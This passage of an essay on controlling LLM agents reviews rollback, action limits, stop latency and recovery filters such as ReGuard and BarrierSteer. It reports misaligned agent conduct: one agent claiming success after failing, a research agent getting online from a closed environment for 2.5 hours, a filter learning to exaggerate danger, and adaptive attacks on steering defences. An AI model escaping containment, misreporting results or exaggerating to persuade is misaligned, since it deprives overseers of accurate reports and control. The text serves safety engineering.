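Returning to a checkpoint often would not solve the original problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In another recorded run, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", wrote to the wrong person and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

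### Limits on single actions and on their total

Engineers can also limit what an agent may request. A typed action contract specifies the information an action requires, the values it accepts, the permission the user needs and whether a person has to confirm it. A contract for refunds might accept only an existing order number and an amount no higher than the price paid. The agent proposes the refund, and the company's own software checks and executes it.

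In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested such contracts in a business application. With the contracts and other safeguards, the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and executed nothing unsafe. With safeguards switched off, it completed 17. The limits helped because a rejected request returned a specific error that the agent could correct. The unrestricted agent received generic errors and sometimes claimed success when it had failed.

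The application's own permission checks stopped most of the unsafe actions even without the contracts. They missed two changes to the wrong record because the user was allowed to make such changes and the requests were correctly formed. The full system catches these errors by listing the possible records and asking the user which one they mean. The sample is small, and Sohail and Haider designed both the system and the tests, but the two errors show why permission checks alone are a weak safeguard.

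A limit on each action also does not limit the total, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that one transfer of 4,800 dollars looks normal, while five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. A limit of 5,000 dollars per transfer would let all five through, totalling 24,000 dollars. A daily limit of 10,000 dollars would stop the third. Marín and Chaudhary propose tracking an agent's past actions to detect such patterns, but they have not yet measured how well their method works. A fixed daily limit is cruder, but it caps the loss even if nobody recognises the pattern.

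### Can anyone stop the agent in time?

As with an aircraft's automatic recovery, the total time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent must be shorter than the time the effect takes to become final.

In September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI got onto the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that it ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the order to stop a research job and the model's last output. An agent that used a tool every five seconds could act 1,800 times in two and a half hours and seven times in 35 seconds.

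The 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring program decides to intervene, so the two figures measure slightly different things. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out this decision. The system also stops model output if it fails itself. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains that the system works by refusing the job's next request to the model. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which occurs because computers briefly store earlier permissions.

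A stop that takes 35 seconds is too slow for many effects, since an email may arrive within a second. Even if an email system held every message for 30 seconds, the message would leave before the slowest stop took effect. If noticing a problem took a minute, deciding took two and stopping took 35 seconds, the system would have to hold messages for more than three and a half minutes. When people take weeks to discover a mistake, as they apparently did with the false tip to the police, no practical holding period is long enough.

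Stopping the model also does not recall requests it has already sent. In Li's simulations, some payment requests took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, and others up to two hours later. If the agent were halted after 35 seconds, those payments would still go through unless somebody cancelled them separately. A halted agent also can't finish a half-completed saga. If it is stopped after booking a flight, for example, it can't cancel the booking. Like a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane, a halted agent may leave a problem that somebody else has to clear up, so the operator needs a list of its unfinished actions and the authority to compensate for them.

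### Withholding irreversible decisions from AI

If undoing and stopping both have limits, the cautious alternative is to keep the irreversible decisions in human hands. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose this in the form of a theorem with three conditions:

1. AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, meaning those that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
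2. They have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, large computing clusters or privileged passwords.
3. Their authority to expand their own abilities and permissions grows no faster than a rate ε, which outsiders fix and review.

Shu and Wei measure a decision-maker's power by its "control mass":

control mass = λ · ι · ρ · φ,

where λ is the number of decisions it makes per unit of time, ι their average impact, ρ the number of places where they take effect, and φ the share that it may carry out without anyone substantively reversing them. The theorem states that under the three conditions, the control mass of every AI system stays below a fixed limit, and that this limit is lower than the control mass of the most powerful human institution. According to the proof, the first condition limits impact, the second limits reach and the third limits growth, while people keep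 control because they have to authorise whatever is irreversible.

As stated, this does not follow. Suppose a human board makes one decision a day with an impact of 1,000, so its control mass is 1,000. An AI system makes 10,000 small, reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and carries out half without anyone reversing them, so its control mass is 5,000. The system can satisfy all three conditions and still have more control mass than the board. The third condition does not set a ceiling either, because something that grows at a constant rate eventually passes any limit. In Shu and Wei's model, an AI system also makes more decisions when people give it more computing power, and none of the conditions prevents them from doing so.

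The proof avoids this by considering only decisions that affect who is in control. But the first two conditions already take those decisions away from the AI, so the theorem adds little to its assumptions. The proof of the Simplex architecture also rests on assumptions, but it derives a new result from them, that the machine stays safe for any number of steps if every step leaves it in a recoverable state. Shu and Wei give an equation for how the system's state changes but never use it in their proof, so the proof cannot show that a long series of permitted actions leaves people able to recover.

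Another of their formulas, which also applies to repeated attacks between restarts, gives the chance of at least one irreversible loss over many actions. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to such a loss, that chance reaches 63% after 10,000 independent actions. Withholding the obviously irreversible decisions from an agent may lower the risk per action, but it doesn't limit the number of actions.

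The proposal is still useful as a design rule and, like Simplex, has the advantage that nobody needs to predict everything the AI might do. Shu and Wei do not claim that it makes AI harmless. They warn that organisations under pressure to be efficient will weaken the boundaries in small, reasonable-looking steps, and that people who approve machine-made decisions in a hurry are not really in control.

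To apply the rule, someone also has to determine in advance which decisions are irreversible, and that can depend on details that no general list would include. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the draft was in a richer text editor, all three browsers lost it.

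## Can a recovery filter be built around a language model?

Engineers would not need a list of irreversible actions if a recovery filter could predict where an agent's next action leads and replace that action when necessary. Pandya, Bland and colleagues built such a filter for language models and tested it in simulation (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

### When refusing is unsafe

Most guardrails, the programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs, classify text as safe or unsafe and block what is unsafe. This is usually enough for a chatbot, because refusing to explain how to build a bomb, for example, leaves the world as it was. But an agent in the middle of a task may be unable to stop safely, like an aeroplane in flight.

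Suppose a language model drives the car towards the wall by choosing a command every second. At 20 m/s, the command "hold the speed" is harmless 45 m from the wall but makes a crash certain at 25 m. A classifier that looks only at the words cannot tell the two situations apart. If the car keeps following its last command, refusing to answer at 25 m also leads to a crash, and so does blocking the command.

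Pandya and colleagues conclude that harm comes from sequences of actions and their effects, so a guardrail should predict those effects and offer a way to recover. They define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overdrawn account, rather than by the text the model produces.

### How ReGuard works

Their filter, ReGuard, has the same parts as the filters for aircraft and robots: a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening. It works in four steps:

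1. ReGuard receives a written description of the situation. In the driving tests, this gives the car's position and heading and its distances from obstacles and the edges of the road. The model's internal encoding of these descriptions and of past actions serves as the state.
2. During training, a simulator carries out each action and measures the failure margin. For driving, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For shopping, it is the budget minus the total in the cart.
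3. A small language model with about a billion parameters learns to estimate the safety value of each action, which is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes this action and then does its best. The training uses the discounted Bellman equation for the safety value.
4. In use, ReGuard lets an action through if its estimated value is positive. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest value.

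For the car at 20 m/s, 50 m from the wall, the exact values are easy to calculate. Braking fully for the next second gives a value of 25 m, and holding the speed gives 5 m. Accelerating at 4 m/s² gives −8 m, because the car would then be 28 m from the wall and need 36 m to stop. The filter would accept either of the first two commands and replace the third with braking.

A language model normally gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score for how well it continues the text. Pandya and colleagues retrain the model so that these scores become safety values. This is straightforward when the answer is a single letter from a list of choices. For whole sentences, training on safety alone tends to produce gibberish, so they restrict the retrained model to tokens that the original model scores as plausible and blend the two models' scores.

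ReGuard doesn't need access to the internals of the agent it guards, so one filter can guard several agents. But learning from text is slow. Training the driving filter took 66 hours on one graphics card, while a comparison filter given the car's true state as three numbers took one hour.

### Driving and shopping tests

In the driving simulation, the car moves at a constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and the model can only choose to steer left, right or straight. The car cannot stop, so the fallback has to find a way through. The table shows what happened when each system did all the steering itself:

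| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the filter given the true state, which the researchers treat as the upper limit. This is good evidence that a small model can learn a recovery policy from text, but weak evidence that larger models cannot, because the models in the comparison are now old and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason. ReGuard had also been trained on this track, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o had not.

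In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a budget of 50 dollars before checkout and could remove at most five items. The number of removals left is part of the state, like a spacecraft's remaining fuel. An agent that uses its removals on cheap items may be unable to get under the budget even though it has not yet checked out. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%). The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small test.

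### Overestimating the fallback

ReGuard's monitor approved 44% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover, a more serious weakness than the success rates suggest. Pandya and colleagues checked the monitor's verdict on each proposed action by allowing the action and then letting the fallback try to keep the car safe. The monitor correctly approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback succeeded.

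Yet the monitor and the filter that had the true state agreed closely about where recovery was possible. Both results make sense if the monitor has learned roughly what an excellent driver could do, while the fallback is a slightly worse driver. Simplex avoids this mismatch by using a set of states proved safe for its particular backup. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard.

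The optimism probably comes from the network's approximation of the exact discounted solution, not from the discount factor. The researchers trained the driving filter to reach a goal as well as avoid obstacles, and for such tasks the exact solution errs toward caution.

A high rejection rate is not enough either. GPT-5 rejected 92% of the unsafe actions but approved only 2% of the safe ones, so it would have interrupted almost every action.

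### Why a one-step warning comes too late

In another test, ReGuard guarded three language models of different sizes and took over only when its monitor rejected a model's choice. The researchers compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail that classifies text. They retrained LlamaGuard to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and it ended the run when it predicted one.

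LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate only because the simulation stopped before the car could crash; a real car would have kept moving. LlamaGuard did not increase the share of runs that reached the goal, whereas ReGuard increased it for all three models.

The researchers then gave LlamaGuard a fallback that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start. This hardly helped. The geometry of the track explains why. The car travels 5 m between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 m, and the obstacles have a radius of 10 m. If the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle, it must start turning at least

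√((12 + 10)² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 m

before reaching the edge. A monitor that warns only when the next 5 m end in a collision gives its warning too late for any fallback.

Like a Simplex filter, ReGuard tests whether recovery will still be possible after the next action, so it can intervene while the fallback can still work.

### Persuading a driver

In a third set of tests, ReGuard gave written advice to a driver played by another language model. It received the correct steering choice and only had to persuade the driver to make it. With ordinary drivers, its advice raised the share of successful runs from 45% to 64%. Some drivers ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, and for them the share rose from 26% to 42%. ReGuard learned to emphasise the danger to these drivers and to write the recommended action in capitals.

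The filter intervened in 62% of the steps with the ordinary drivers and 72% with the others. Unlike simulated drivers, real drivers might tire of urgent advice and start to ignore it, as F-16 pilots did with their warnings. Rewarding a filter for persuading people may also teach it to exaggerate.

### Steering a model's internal states

Other researchers apply control theory inside the language model. As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The hidden states form a path, and a filter can try to keep this path away from regions that lead to harmful text.

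Karnik and Bansal (2025) use reachability to build a recovery filter around a language model in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. They train a network to estimate the margin by which the rest of the response will avoid being offensive. If the estimated margin falls below a threshold, their method tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the largest estimated margin. The more cautious of the method's two versions gives warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average.

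A negative estimate here predicts what the model will write if nobody intervenes. Steering can therefore still work, whereas nothing could prevent failure from a lost state in front of the wall. On prompts that had led to offensive text, steering made between 54% and 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model. Some of these responses made less sense, including one that asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

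For Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of the offensive responses but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. On one test set, about 14% of this model's responses were offensive. If the same rates hold there, 1,000 responses would produce about 138 correct warnings and 215 false ones. Harm was also defined narrowly, as language that a classifier trained on tweets labeled offensive, so polite but dangerous advice would count as safe. The same classifier defined failure during training and was also used to evaluate the results, so the method could score well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

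*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses control barrier functions instead. It trains classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, and treats each classifier's output as the function h, which must not become negative. A formula then gives the smallest change to the hidden state that meets the barrier condition. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, combining 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%.

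Attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence did better, succeeding in 25% of attempts against Qwen2-1.5B and 53% against Gemma 2, compared with 62% and 70% without the defence. Raising the constant α strengthens the steering by forcing a faster return from outside the safe region, where h is negative. For Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the refusal of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even with α at 0.01, the model's score on a mathematics test was about half its score without steering.

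The method comes with a theorem which assumes that the filter can change the hidden state directly in any direction. This makes the barrier condition easy to meet. It is harder to ensure that the region the classifiers label safe corresponds to safe text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on this correspondence and that it covers hidden states, not the words the model writes.

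### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study a language model or other AI that acts as part of a machine's controller. They define agency as the authority to change the controller while it is running, and distinguish five levels. Each level includes the powers of those below it:

| Level | What the agent may change during operation |
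|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's settings |
| 3 | Which tool or controller is in use |
| 4 | How the components are connected |
| 5 | The goals and the design of the controller |

Their main result is that these powers draw on a shared margin of stability. Suppose a system settles towards its target at a rate r when nobody changes the controller. If the agent adapts the settings and switches between controllers, the system is sure to settle as long as

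r > A + D + (ln ν)/τ.

Here A is the penalty for adaptation and D is the penalty for delays, such as the time the agent spends reasoning or waiting for a tool. A switch can multiply a measure of the system's distance from its target by up to ν, and τ is the average time between switches. Levels 4 and 5 add similar terms.

In the simulation, r is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2. Without adaptation or delay, the system needs (ln 2.2)/0.609, or about 1.3 s, to offset one switch. Two controllers that are each stable can therefore make the system unstable if the agent alternates between them too quickly. With moderate adaptation, a short delay and 4 s between switches, the destabilizing effects added up to 0.39 and the system settled. With fast adaptation, a longer delay and 0.4 s between switches, they added up to 5.27 and the system diverged.

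An engineer who gives an agent a slower reasoning model should therefore make it switch controllers less often, even if each change seems acceptable alone. But the simulations used simple systems with two main variables and no language model, and Eslami and Yu concede that the necessary bounds may be hard to verify for a language model. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. A stable controller that would eventually bring a car to rest 1 m short of a wall can still hit the wall if it overshoots first.

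### Tasks without a simulator

ReGuard learned from a simulator with a clear measure of failure. An agent that runs somebody's office has no such simulator or measure, and its state includes files, promises and other people's expectations. This is the main objection to recovery filters for language models. Pandya and colleagues list the need for a simulator and a fixed definition of failure as limitations of their method.

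A language model could take the simulator's place. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main version of Python to make a project run. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but can break other programs that depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. Their guardrail uses a language model to predict the immediate and later effects of each action, and sends risky actions back to the agent with advice. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests. But they classed all the risks in one set as short-term, so that result provides little evidence that the guardrail can predict later effects.

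Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this kind of prediction with newer models. In one version, the agent could consult the predictions but was free to ignore them. In another, the guardrail blocked actions with bad predicted effects until the agent revised them. The table compares no predictions with the blocking version:

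| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Confirmed safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four models safer in digital tasks, but only one clearly benefited in the simulated household. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital tasks. Optional predictions lowered the digital safety score for two of the models.

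The predictions were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Predictions further into the future were also much less reliable, and a recovery filter depends most on those.

When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the prediction contains. Even predictions the researchers had checked in a sandbox did not prevent later violations. A prediction that the next action is harmless can be correct even if that action leaves the agent unable to avoid harm later.

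### Limits on what can be measured

The lack of a small state may be easier to overcome. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a small recurrent network that updates a compact summary of risk after each step, instead of repeatedly using a large language model to make predictions. Monitoring then takes less computation, but the summary can only reflect dangers that can be learned from the training data.

Agreeing on what counts as failure is harder. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, built a supervising model for conversations, including autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. It checks the conversation as a whole, because replies that are acceptable individually can become harmful together. It can reject a reply, request another or redirect the conversation. They offer no absolute guarantee, because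 the system's estimate of the conversation's state is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules.

An engineer could reply that a filter can limit measurable properties of the system the agent controls, such as a bank balance, a machine's temperature or the number of messages sent, without a model of the whole task. Simplex filters do this for machines.

Suppose an agent manages an account with 2,000 euros, of which 1,200 must remain for living costs. It wants to sign a contract for 100 euros a month with a minimum term of twelve months. A filter that checks only the balance would allow this, because 1,900 euros remain after the first payment. But the contract commits the owner to 1,200 euros in total, which leaves only 800 if no other money comes in. The filter therefore has to use

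margin = balance − committed payments − 1,200.

The committed payments play the same role as the car's stopping distance. The filter would calculate this margin as −400 euros and reject the contract, without using a language model to predict anything. It would need a reliable record of commitments, and someone would still have to make sure that rejecting a payment is safe. Refusing to renew an insurance policy, for example, could cost far more than the premium.

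This reply is convincing for harms that engineers can measure and whose causes they understand. A spending limit does not stop an agent from emailing a confidential file. A separate rule could block attachments to unapproved addresses, but it would not detect an agent that paraphrases the file in the body of the email.
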